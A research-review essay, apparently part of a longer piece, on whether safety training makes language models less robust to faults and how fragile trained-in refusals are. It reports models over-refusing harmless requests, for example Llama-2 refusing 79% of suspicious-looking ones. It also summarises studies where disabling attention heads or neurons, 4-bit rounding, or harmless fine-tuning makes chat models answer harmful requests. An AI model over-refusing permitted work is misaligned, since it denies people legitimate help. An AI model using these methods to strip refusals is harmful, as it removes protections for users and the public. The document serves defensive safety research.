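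Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded the weights of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to 3 bits after each training stage. A stage that taught general reasoning made the model much more sensitive to rounding. Its sensitivity then fell during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training, which the developers used to promote alignment. The released model is a weighted average of the preference-trained version and the earlier reasoning version, and it lost less from rounding than either. Averaging weights also reduced the visible tax in Sun and colleagues' tests, so it might help with both kinds of loss.

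Post-training also seemed to help LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), the instruct version with 3-bit weights lost about 5% on mathematics and coding tasks, while the base version lost up to 10%.

One experiment does show a small loss. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo3.1-32B two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which one was about animals. While the model processed one of the sentences, they set randomly chosen numbers in every layer's output to zero and scaled up the rest. The base version stayed at least 95% accurate with up to 72% of the numbers set to zero. That limit fell to 64% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 66% after preference training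 and stayed there in the final model. When they added random noise instead, the limit was 0.08 for every version except the supervised fine-tuned one, where it was 0.07.

All four versions answered such questions correctly when undamaged, so an ordinary test would not have shown a difference between them. The drop from 72% to 66% could therefore be a hidden robustness loss. But the difference is small and comes from one very easy task, and the researchers measured these limits only to choose settings for another experiment. The drop appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training did not add to it.

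### Redundant units as an "alignment budget"

If a model has spare capacity, developers could deliberately use it for alignment. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) proposed training only a model's redundant units, which they called an "alignment budget", and freezing the rest. The units already responsible for useful abilities would not change, so the visible tax should be small.

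To find redundant units, they gave each unit $j$ an importance score:

$$I_j = \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,\lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_j$ is the unit's activity, $\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ is how much that activity varies across a set of texts, and $w_j$ contains the unit's outgoing weights. Li and Kim calculated the score once on ordinary texts and once on safety prompts, and counted the units with the lowest combined scores as redundant.

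Li and Kim tested the proposal on Llama-7B, training either the whole model or only the most redundant 20% of its units on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Training the whole model lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 9.2 to 8.8, while training only the redundant units raised it to 13.4. But on the MMLU exam questions, training only those units raised the score from 32.2 to 33.7, while training the whole model raised it to 37.8. They did no safety training in this test and assumed that a method that worked for general alignment would also work for safety.

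A unit that looks redundant in an undamaged model may still be useful as a backup. An idle backup's activity barely varies, so it would get a low importance score even if the model depended on it after another component failed. If alignment training repurposed such a unit, the model would perform as well as before until that other component failed. There would be no such loss if the unit did nothing even after damage. Freezing the rest of the model might even protect other components that compensate for damage.

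Li and Kim did not test the trained model under damage, and no later study appears to have checked whether this method makes a model less robust. They did show that removing redundant units can harm a model. Removing the 14.8% of units they classed as redundant in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut its average accuracy from 58.3% to 55.5% and raised the success rate of attacks from 10.0% to 14.6%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they classed only 6.6% as redundant, and removing them lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points.

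Li and Kim counted 14.9% of the units in Llama-2-7B as redundant before Meta's alignment training and 14.85% afterwards, and about four-fifths of the units that were redundant before were still redundant. This is some evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't generally use up spare capacity. However, the importance score doesn't separate working backups from units that do nothing, so the number of backups could have changed while the total stayed the same.

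### Typing errors and reworded prompts

Garbled questions are also faults, and researchers can test how models handle them without access to the network's internals. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) compared base and instruct models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and concluded that the instruct models performed more consistently across altered instructions. But many of the alterations changed the task, for example by banning semicolons instead of commas. The result may mainly show that instruct models are better at following instructions, which developers train them to do.

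Their test with typing errors is closer to a real disturbance. The table shows MMLU scores for the four models they tested in both versions, on the original questions and on the same questions with errors in half the words.

| Model | Base: original → with errors | Loss | Instruct: original → with errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6 → 44.6 | 5.0 | 56.9 → 52.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.8 → 58.3 | 3.4 | 50.2 → 43.6 | 6.6 |
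| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 → 57.7 | 5.8 | 68.0 → 60.9 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 → 52.7 | 6.4 | 59.6 → 53.9 | 5.7 |

The instruct version lost more in Gemma-7B and Llama and less in the other two models. When Kodavali and Singh repeated the process with different random errors, MMLU scores typically varied by half a point to one point. Only the difference for Gemma-7B is clearly larger than that.

A model's sensitivity to wording may depend on how developers instruction-tune it. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tuned five base models on three datasets and measured how much each model's behaviour changed when they misspelled, reworded or reformatted a prompt without changing its meaning. Standard instruction tuning, in which the model learns only from the response, not the prompt, often made models more sensitive than before.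 Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with all three datasets.

The researchers also varied how strongly the model learned from the prompt and from the response. Giving the response less weight consistently reduced sensitivity. The standard setting was the least sensitive in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but this means little on its own because it was one of 35 settings. The comparison with the base models is better evidence that ordinary instruction tuning can reduce robustness, and the effect of changing the weights suggests that developers could avoid some of the loss.

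### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. Researchers would train one copy on safety examples and another on the same number of ordinary examples. Yoon and colleagues came close with their matched checkpoints, but they mixed the safety examples into the instruction tuning.

Public checkpoints could provide an easier first test. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) lists versions of Llama-3.1-8B from before post-training and after successive stages of the Tülu 3 programme, and Olmo's developers have released similar checkpoints. Testing these would show when a model's tolerance changes, but no stage consists of safety training alone.

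Both copies need the same number of training steps and the same learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that sensitivity to rounding rose sharply when developers lowered the learning rate late in pretraining, so a difference in learning rate could look like an effect of safety training. Repeating the training several times would show how much copies differ by chance.

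Before damaging either copy, the researchers should check that the safety training worked and that the benchmark scores still match. They would then search each copy separately for the core components and their backups, since training may have moved them. They should use one set of prompts for this search and another for the measurements, as Gong and colleagues did when they tested their method on other tasks. Freezing one backup at a time would then show how much each one repairs.

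The researchers could then measure each copy's self-repair margin, which is how much more damage it survives when the later components are free to respond than when they are frozen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the copy without safety training fails after losing 5 logits of direct contribution, or 4 with the later components frozen, so its margin is 1 logit. If the safety-trained copy fails at 4.2 logits, or 4 with the later components frozen, its margin has fallen to 0.2, which accounts for the whole 0.8-logit drop in the damage it survives. If it fails at 4.2 logits, or 3.2 with the later components frozen, its margin is still 1 logit. In that case, the right answer probably had a smaller lead from the start, which a benchmark that counts only correct answers would miss.

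They should report the damage both in logits and as a fraction of the original lead, because the two copies could rank differently on the two measures. They should also try several kinds of fault, because a test with random noise alone could miss a weakness to more harmful changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that models kept nearly the same scores when their weights moved some distance in a random direction, but quickly lost their abilities when the weights moved in the most harmful direction. Using chat templates and scoring whole answers as well as single tokens would make the results more relevant to deployed models.

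Two more copies could test the alignment budget. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) describes a suitable method, which trains equal-sized groups of attention heads on the same data for the same number of steps while freezing the rest. One copy would receive safety training only in its redundant units, and the other only in the same number of randomly chosen units. If the two copies became equally safe and kept the same benchmark scores, but the first failed under less damage, some of the supposedly redundant units had probably been working as spares.

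## How much redundancy does the trained-in safety behaviour have?

Safety training could leave the rest of a network as robust as before and still produce a behaviour that breaks easily. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when intact but only 80% after a small fault. A developer who accepted lower capability scores in return for the 99% gets less protection than they would expect from the safety test. This matters because developers usually test the original model, while many people run compressed copies of it or train it further.

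### A few attention heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two Llama and two Qwen. They ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to refusals, disabled increasing numbers of the top-ranked heads, and had another model judge the answers to 50 harmful requests. Disabling even a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused a request when intact but answered it fluently with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled.

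In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 requests, so the model seems to use much the same heads whatever it is refusing. The tests did not prevent the other heads from compensating, but any self-repair was too weak to preserve the refusals.

The results are harder to interpret when more heads are disabled. With about 200 disabled, the models' answers became very short or incoherent, and 46% of the older Qwen model's replies were evasive, such as saying it was not sure what the user meant. A judge that looks only for harmful content would count such replies as safe, even though the model had stopped working properly.

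### Making other components learn to refuse

Huang and colleagues then tried to spread the behaviour over more heads. They trained the models further on 256 harmful requests, and at each step they switched off every head with probability $p = 0.5$. This is a form of dropout. If $o_h$ is the normal output of head $h$, the rest of the network receives

$$\tilde{o}_h = \frac{m_h}{1-p}\,o_h$$

where $m_h$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the head's average contribution the same. A refusal that depends on one head now fails in half of the training steps, but a refusal that any of four heads could produce alone fails in only one step in 16. The training therefore favours backups. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions, with every head switched on, to preserve the models' other abilities.

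After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers disabled heads. Four kinds of jailbreak that had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time on the original models now succeeded at most 2% of the time on three of the models and at most 21% on Qwen2. The largest fall on any of seven capability benchmarks was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on a set of science questions, so the visible tax was small. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests hardly changed, although Llama-2 already refused 79% of them.

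Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals. They did not report results for a copy trained on the same examples with all its heads switched on, so the extra safety examples might explain part of the improvement.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) included that kind of control, but for neurons instead of heads, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. After identifying the neurons that mattered most to refusals, the researchers gave each model more preference training and disabled those neurons in stages, the most important first, so the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. They then switched the original neurons back on with their weights unchanged, which should have given the model both its old way of refusing and a new one.

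To test this, they ran a new search for the most important safety neurons in each retrained model and disabled them. They scored the answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a detailed harmful answer). In Sun and colleagues' scores on the same benchmark, higher meant safer. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the highest score each request reached over five rounds of damage.

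| Further training given to Gemma-2-2B | Harmfulness after damage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training with nothing disabled | 0.52 |
| Same, disabling random neurons in stages | 0.50 |
| Same, disabling all the safety neurons at the start | 0.38 |
| Same, disabling the safety neurons in stages | 0.23 |

Preference training alone accounts for about 40% of the improvement, so some of the benefit that Huang and colleagues found may also have come from extra training. But the choice of neurons clearly mattered, since disabling random ones added almost nothing. The staged method also worked in the other three models, reducing Llama-3-8B's score from 0.81 to 0.11 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.74 to 0.33. Tripling the rounds of damage raised Gemma's score only from 0.23 to 0.27.

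Capability losses were modest but uneven. MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on a set of science questions. All four models gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2% to 4%, while the other models' rates stayed level or fell.

These results are what one would expect if the models had gained redundancy, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not directly measure how widely the behaviour had spread. Their search might have become worse at finding the important neurons, although two other ways of disrupting refusals inside the network also became much less effective. The training might instead have made the models more inclined to refuse in general, which would also make their refusals harder to disrupt. Disabling only the original safety neurons again in the finished model would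 test more directly whether the new mechanism can produce refusals on its own.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding the weights changes almost every component at once, so it could make a main head and its backup fail together.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) tested how Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals held up under such disturbances. Liu, Wu and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, rounded both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers), or added random noise to one or the other. They then gave the original model 100 more steps of safety training and repeated the tests. In the table, the general score is the average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

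| Disturbance | Harmful answers, before → after extra safety training | General score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% → 6.7% | 67.8 → 66.5 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% → 9.0% | 65.3 → 62.7 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% → 14.7% | 56.0 → 54.5 |
| Noise in weights | 16.7% → 12.0% | 59.9 → 60.2 |
| Noise in activations | 25.7% → 21.1% | 56.9 → 56.6 |

Before the extra training, rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers while lowering the general score by only 2.5 points. Someone who checked only the compressed model's capabilities might have accepted it.

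The extra safety training reduced harmful answers under every disturbance. It also made refusals more tolerant of rounding. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the rate of harmful answers by 10.3 percentage points before the training and by 2.3 points after it. The training barely changed the effect of noise in the activations, which added 15.0 points before and 14.4 after, so under noise the model mostly benefited from starting at a lower rate.

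The general scores help test whether safety training makes a model's other abilities less robust, because two matched checkpoints were each tested intact and with the same faults. Rounding the weights lowered the scores by 2.5 points before the extra safety training and 3.8 points after it, which could be a small robustness loss. But the drop from noise in the weights shrank from 7.8 points to 6.3, and the drop from noise in the activations shrank from 10.9 to 9.9. Together, these results show no sign of a general loss of robustness. The test is limited because Meta had already given the first checkpoint safety training, no copy received 100 steps of ordinary training for comparison, and the scores do not isolate self-repair.

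Liu and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to noise in its weights as

$$\text{gap}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\bigl[f(\theta + \rho v)\bigr] - f(\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the model's error on safety examples, $\theta$ its weights, $v$ a random direction and $\rho$ the size of the disturbance. A large gap means the model behaves safely at its exact weights but less safely at nearby ones. To reduce the gap, the researchers finished with a different training method, which shifts the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the errors, and moves the weights towards the side with the lower error. This added 13% to the training time. With 4-bit weights and activations, the share of harmful answers fell from 14.7% to 12.3%, but with 4-bit weights alone it stayed at 9.0%.

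### Comparing rounding with random errors of the same size

Studies of 4-bit models disagree about whether rounding makes them refuse less or more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether rounding in particular causes these changes or any disturbance of that size would. If refusals depended on a mechanism that any disturbance would upset, random errors as large as the rounding errors should have a similar effect.

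Kaya first compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, but when a reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, the 4-bit copy continued it 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

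For the control, Kaya took the error that rounding had introduced into each set of weights $W$:

$$E = W_{\text{rounded}} - W$$

Kaya then built six copies of each of the two affected models with random errors of the same size as the real ones. Three copies had the real errors shuffled into different positions, and three had random noise. On average, these copies complied 1.1 points less than the original for Llama and 0.4 points more for Qwen2.5, and neither average differed clearly from zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real error by using $W - E$, the estimated change in behaviour also reversed, though neither reversal was statistically significant alone. When Kaya scaled the real error up or down, the change in behaviour scaled almost in proportion.

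This control showed that the changes depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not on a general tendency for damage to make Llama more cautious and Qwen2.5 less cautious. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model. So if one 4-bit copy of a model passes its safety tests, a developer can't assume that another 4-bit copy is safe.

The averages hide some large individual effects. Llama complied 7.3 points less with one shuffled error and 6.5 points more with one sample of noise, but six copies are too few to show how often changes this large occur. The most worrying case for ordinary testing is a Llama copy with half the real rounding error, which predicted text almost exactly as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less. An increase in compliance could be just as hard to notice.

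Liu and colleagues' figures also suggest that the pattern of the changes to the weights matters, although they did not match the size of their noise to the rounding error. Their mildest noise raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity (a measure of error in predicting ordinary text) from 8.3 to 10.4, while 4-bit rounding raised it to 9.0. But the noise increased harmful answers only to 14.7%, compared with 21.0% for rounding.

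### Harmless fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a released model on examples from their own field, such as customer questions or medical notes. This also changes the weights, but much more systematically than random noise does.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmless instructions: the released chat model, a copy first trained on 256 extra safety examples, and a copy first trained on 10,000. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered.

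| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

The versions with extra safety training had perfect scores beforehand, but three of the four then did worse than the released model. Only Llama trained on 10,000 safety examples did better, and that training had already lowered its MMLU score by 5.6 points.

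The accompanying loss of general ability was about 5 points on MMLU for Qwen's released model and almost 14 for Llama's. Guo and colleagues describe the loss as mild, which is fair only for Qwen. The method of fine-tuning also mattered. When the researchers trained only a small add-on to Llama's released model, the model answered 2.4% of the harmful requests after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000.

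One explanation for the damage is that a few of the harmless examples conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted with it least. The three Llama versions still answered more than half of the harmful requests, so conflicting examples can make the damage worse but are not necessary for it.

### Routing and curvature

Guo and colleagues explain this as a failure of routing, meaning that after fine-tuning the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. In the cooling system, this would be like a sensor that still detects heat after the pump has stopped. Recognition and refusal are in series, so a backup for recognition does not help if refusal fails.

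Several results support this. At each layer, the researchers compared the network's internal scores for words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Without any retraining, starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples. The model could hardly have relearnt to recognise harm from a fixed phrase.

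Another of their results is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. But a model computes its next-token scores directly from that state, so copying it was almost bound to restore most of the difference.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation based on curvature. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, they approximate the loss of safety as

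$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sharply the model's safe behaviour changes as the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions are very sensitive and most are not. A random change to billions of weights would barely move them in the sensitive directions, which would fit Kaya's finding that random errors had little effect on average.

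Harmless fine-tuning may begin by missing them too. But the direction of training changes as the weights move, and it can gradually bend towards the sensitive directions. Under the theory's conditions, the distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of the training time $t$. The loss of safety depends on the square of that distance, so early in training it grows at least in proportion to

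$$\lambda\,\gamma^2\,t^4$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how sensitive those directions are, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the fine-tuning bends towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16, so a check early in training could find almost no damage shortly before refusals begin to fail. The derivation assumes that the model starts out exactly optimal for safety, which no real model is.

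The two explanations agree that safety depends on few directions. Guo and colleagues found that the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions. But Springer and colleagues expect the aligned model to have sharp curvature from the start, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, it rose again in the final layers, by a factor of 11 in the last one. Some of the sharp curvature may therefore result from the fine-tuning instead of being there from the start.

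### When safety training adds robustness

More safety training sometimes helps a model keep refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned copies of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 preference examples and then fine-tuned each copy on school maths problems. Before the fine-tuning, every copy gave harmful answers to at most 1% of the test requests, so a safety test at that stage could not have distinguished them. Afterwards, the copy aligned on 65,600 examples gave harmful answers 15% of the time, compared with 33% for the one aligned on 22,500.

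The size of this difference is uncertain, because the paper also gives 47% and 53% for the smaller amount of data and 11% for the larger, but the copy with more safety training does better whichever figures are used. The result reversed when the researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B. After the maths training, the copy with 65,600 alignment examples gave harmful answers more often (22%) than the copy with 22,500 (12%). Together with Guo and colleagues' results, this suggests that the amount of safety data alone does not determine how well refusals survive.

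Perin and colleagues also made the safety behaviour more robust without further training, by amplifying the strongest components of the change that alignment had made to the weights. After fine-tuning on a set of harmless general instructions, the amplified Llama-2 gave harmful answers 7% of the time, compared with 52% without the amplification. However, the amplification increased the visible tax by lowering the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, measured before any fine-tuning.

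Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the content of the training matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One received only the standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mixture with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

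The researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which can also make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The model with the beneficial traits kept higher alignment scores and lost less of its earlier performance. Because both models had been trained with equal computing power, extra training alone cannot explain the difference, which makes this better evidence than a comparison with an untouched original. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not yet isolated the cause. The traits might have become harder to remove because more of the network supports them, or because the standard mixture already rewarded similar behaviour. Disabling the same share of each model's most important components would help distinguish these explanations.

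## How could a lost margin be turned into a cost?

A hidden robustness loss costs nothing until a fault occurs. Its expected cost therefore depends on how often faults occur, how many more of them now end in failure, and how much each failure costs. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for safety training. The procedure here is a new proposal that combines methods reliability engineers use for hardware, and the numbers in its main example are invented.

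### Adding up the extra failures

The developer starts with two matched checkpoints and a list of the faults that the deployed model is likely to meet, with an estimate of how many tasks each fault affects. They inject each fault into both checkpoints, run the same tasks, and count the failures. The hidden loss is then

$$H = N \sum_f q_f\,\bigl(p_f^{\text{safe}} - p_f^{\text{plain}}\bigr)\,c_f$$

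Here $N$ is the number of tasks per month and $q_f$ is the share of them that fault $f$ affects. Under that fault, the checkpoint with safety training fails with probability $p_f^{\text{safe}}$ and the one without it fails with probability $p_f^{\text{plain}}$. Each failure costs $c_f$.

The sum leaves out tasks without a fault because any change on those tasks is part of the visible tax. If the failure rate on those tasks has also changed, the developer should subtract that change from each bracket.

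Safety training also prevents failures, and the developer should subtract what those would have cost. Suppose it prevents 500 harmful answers a month that would have cost $100 each. That $50,000 benefit would outweigh a hidden loss of $18,000, but the loss would still matter because a different training method might bring the same benefit without it. The developer should count harmful answers either in the failure rates or in this separate benefit, because counting them in both would exaggerate the benefit. The developer also needs to measure the benefit with faults present, because rounding the weights can weaken refusals.

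### An invented month

Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a month. Rounded weights affect 5% of them, perhaps because the developer uses a compressed copy at busy times. Corrupted context, such as a garbled document, affects another 0.1%. On tasks without these faults, the model fails 1% of the time both before and after safety training.

| Condition | Tasks a month | Failure rate without → with safety training | Failures without → with | Extra failures |
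|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9,490,000 | 1.0% → 1.0% | 94,900 → 94,900 | 0 |
| Rounded weights | 500,000 | 2.0% → 2.6% | 10,000 → 13,000 | 3,000 |
| Corrupted context | 10,000 | 10% → 16% | 1,000 → 1,600 | 600 |
| All tasks | 10,000,000 | 1.059% → 1.095% | 105,900 → 109,500 | 3,600 |

At $5 per failure, the 3,600 extra failures cost $18,000 a month. Rounded weights account for five-sixths of that cost, although corrupted context raises the failure rate ten times as much on the tasks it affects.

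The table assumes that the two faults never affect the same task. If they occurred independently, about 500 tasks a month would have both, and the number could be much higher if heavy traffic made both more likely. A combination that does much more damage than either fault alone needs its own row.

### Paying to get the margin back

If a remedy costs less than the loss, the developer can pay for the remedy instead. The restoration cost is the least the developer can spend to return the system to its earlier probability of failure. Suppose a check costs $10,000 a month and catches 5% of all failures in time to correct them. It would catch 5,475 of the 109,500 failures and leave 104,025, which is fewer than the 105,900 before safety training. The restoration cost is therefore at most $10,000 a month, which caps the hidden loss at that amount instead of $18,000. A check that caught 3.3% of failures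 would be enough to restore the earlier probability.

The cap applies only if the developer was not already using the check. At $5 per failure, the check would save more than $26,000 a month even without safety training, so a sensible developer might have bought it already. In that case, safety training would add 3,420 failures that the check misses, costing $17,100, and the developer would need a different remedy. As with the spare pumps, the cost of lost reliability depends on the protection already in place.

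The invented check is also cheap, at a tenth of a cent per task, but real checks can cost much more. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of how to place checks in AI agents' workflows, found that checking a single output could increase the cost of producing it by up to 53 times and the waiting time by up to 29 times. Those are the worst cases, but in this example a remedy only has to cost more than 0.18 cents per task to exceed the hidden loss.

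A check is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models systems of several AI agents, gives a simple correction:

$$q_{\text{eff}} = q\,(1-\rho)$$

Here $q$ is the share of failures the checker would catch if it shared no weaknesses with the model, and $\rho$ is the probability that the cause of a model failure also affects the checker. If $\rho$ is 0.4, a checker with a $q$ of 5% catches only 3% of failures. In the example, it would stop 3,285 failures, too few to offset the 3,600 that safety training added.

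The checker may also deteriorate without anyone noticing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a choice between a cheap automated test, which becomes unreliable when a shared tool degrades, and a more expensive reviewer independent of the tool. In the model, a check is worth running when it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. As degradation becomes more likely, the best choice can switch from the test to the reviewer, or to no check if the reviewer costs too much. The paper tests this rule only in simulations with invented costs and error rates, so the rule can help organise the decision but is not evidence about real systems.

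The developer could remove the fault instead of adding a check. If the model ran without rounded weights, the 500,000 affected tasks would fail 1% of the time instead of 2.6%, which would prevent 8,000 failures. This would be the better remedy if the extra computing power cost less than $10,000.

Another option is to train the model to tolerate faults. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion parameters while randomly dropping small blocks of weights from the calculations. These models kept almost all of their capacity at fault rates up to the one used in training, whereas ordinary models deteriorated as soon as faults appeared. However, the fault-tolerant models needed more training text to reach the same performance, and they used part of their capacity to absorb errors.

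McCourt and colleagues trained their models from scratch with faults present, so their results don't show whether a short extra round of training could restore a margin that safety training had removed. They also found that ordinary models sometimes performed worse under faults as they trained on more text, which is another reason to give both matched checkpoints the same amount of training.

### Why the developer has to inject the faults

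The developer could run both checkpoints on an ordinary mix of tasks and compare their overall failure rates. To detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each checkpoint needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

tasks. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

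In the example, the overall failure rate rises only from 1.059% to 1.095%, and detecting this rise takes about 1.3 million tasks per checkpoint. If the developer rounds the weights for every test task, the failure rates are 2.0% and 2.6%, and about 10,000 tasks are enough. If every task has corrupted context, about 490 are enough. Running both checkpoints on the same tasks would usually reduce the number of tasks needed further.

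Estimating the monthly cost of a loss takes more tasks than detecting the loss. If the developer ran 10,000 tasks per checkpoint and measured exactly the expected rise of 0.6 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. The loss from rounding could then be between $4,600 and $25,400 a month. To estimate it to within 20%, the developer would need about 120,000 tasks per checkpoint.

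Fault injection also cannot show that the visible tax is zero. A rise in the failure rate without faults from 1.00% to 1.04% would add about 3,800 failures a month, slightly more than the whole hidden loss. Detecting that rise would take about a million tasks without faults per checkpoint. A benchmark with a few thousand questions would be too small to detect it, so two checkpoints with matching scores may differ by more than the hidden loss the developer is trying to price.

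### Unknown frequencies and uneven damage

A developer knows how many tasks it runs on rounded weights, but may not know how often a user's documents are garbled or a chip makes an unnoticed error. It can still calculate how common a fault would have to be to justify a remedy. In the example, the extra failures from rounding cost $3,000 a month for every 1% of tasks it affects. A $10,000 remedy that stopped only those failures would be worth buying if rounding affected more than 3.3% of tasks.

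The damage from a fault also depends on where and when it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models during 13 kinds of task. On a programming test, the models' average accuracy was 42.4% without a fault. It fell to 37.4% when the flip changed a stored weight as the model produced its first token, but only to 41.9% when the flip came at a random later step. In a separate test, flips in the last three or four layers did the most damage. Huang and colleagues suggest that errors in earlier layers did less harm because later layers could partly correct them. The developer's list should therefore have several entries for a flipped bit, each with its own failure rate.

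*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that disabling as few as three neurons could make a model with billions of parameters collapse. Random fault injection gives a fair average for faults that strike at random, but it would almost never hit all three of those neurons, so it could badly underestimate the damage from faults that affect particular components.

Engineers can often calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts. This doesn't work for a language model, because each layer depends on the output of earlier layers and a disabled head's best substitute can change with the input. The hidden-loss formula therefore uses the measured failure rate of the whole model under each fault. But the developer must then test combinations of faults separately, and 32 components that can each work or fail have more than four billion combinations.

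*Probabilistic State Space Enumeration in Neural Network Computation* (Li, Han and Lam, 2026) adapts a method from communications networks that lists the most probable combinations first. Li, Han and Lam divided the neurons in each layer into 32 groups and gave each group a probability of being switched on. Depending on the model, an average of 1,020 to 4,725 on/off combinations per layer covered 95% of the total probability, which is few enough to test.

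However, Li and colleagues calculated their probabilities from the pattern of the weights and used them to speed up the model, so the probabilities don't estimate how often faults occur. The method also assumes that the groups switch on and off independently. A single hardware fault could disable several groups at once, and the groups' contributions can cancel or reinforce each other, so even accurate probabilities would not show which combinations do the most damage.

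### Spare weights or spare safeguards

A developer can add redundancy inside the network or around it. The standard way to add it inside is to store three copies of a number and use the value that at least two of them share. Copying every weight would triple the storage, so *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) copies only the 1% of weights that contribute most to the network's output, which adds about 2% to the number of stored weights.

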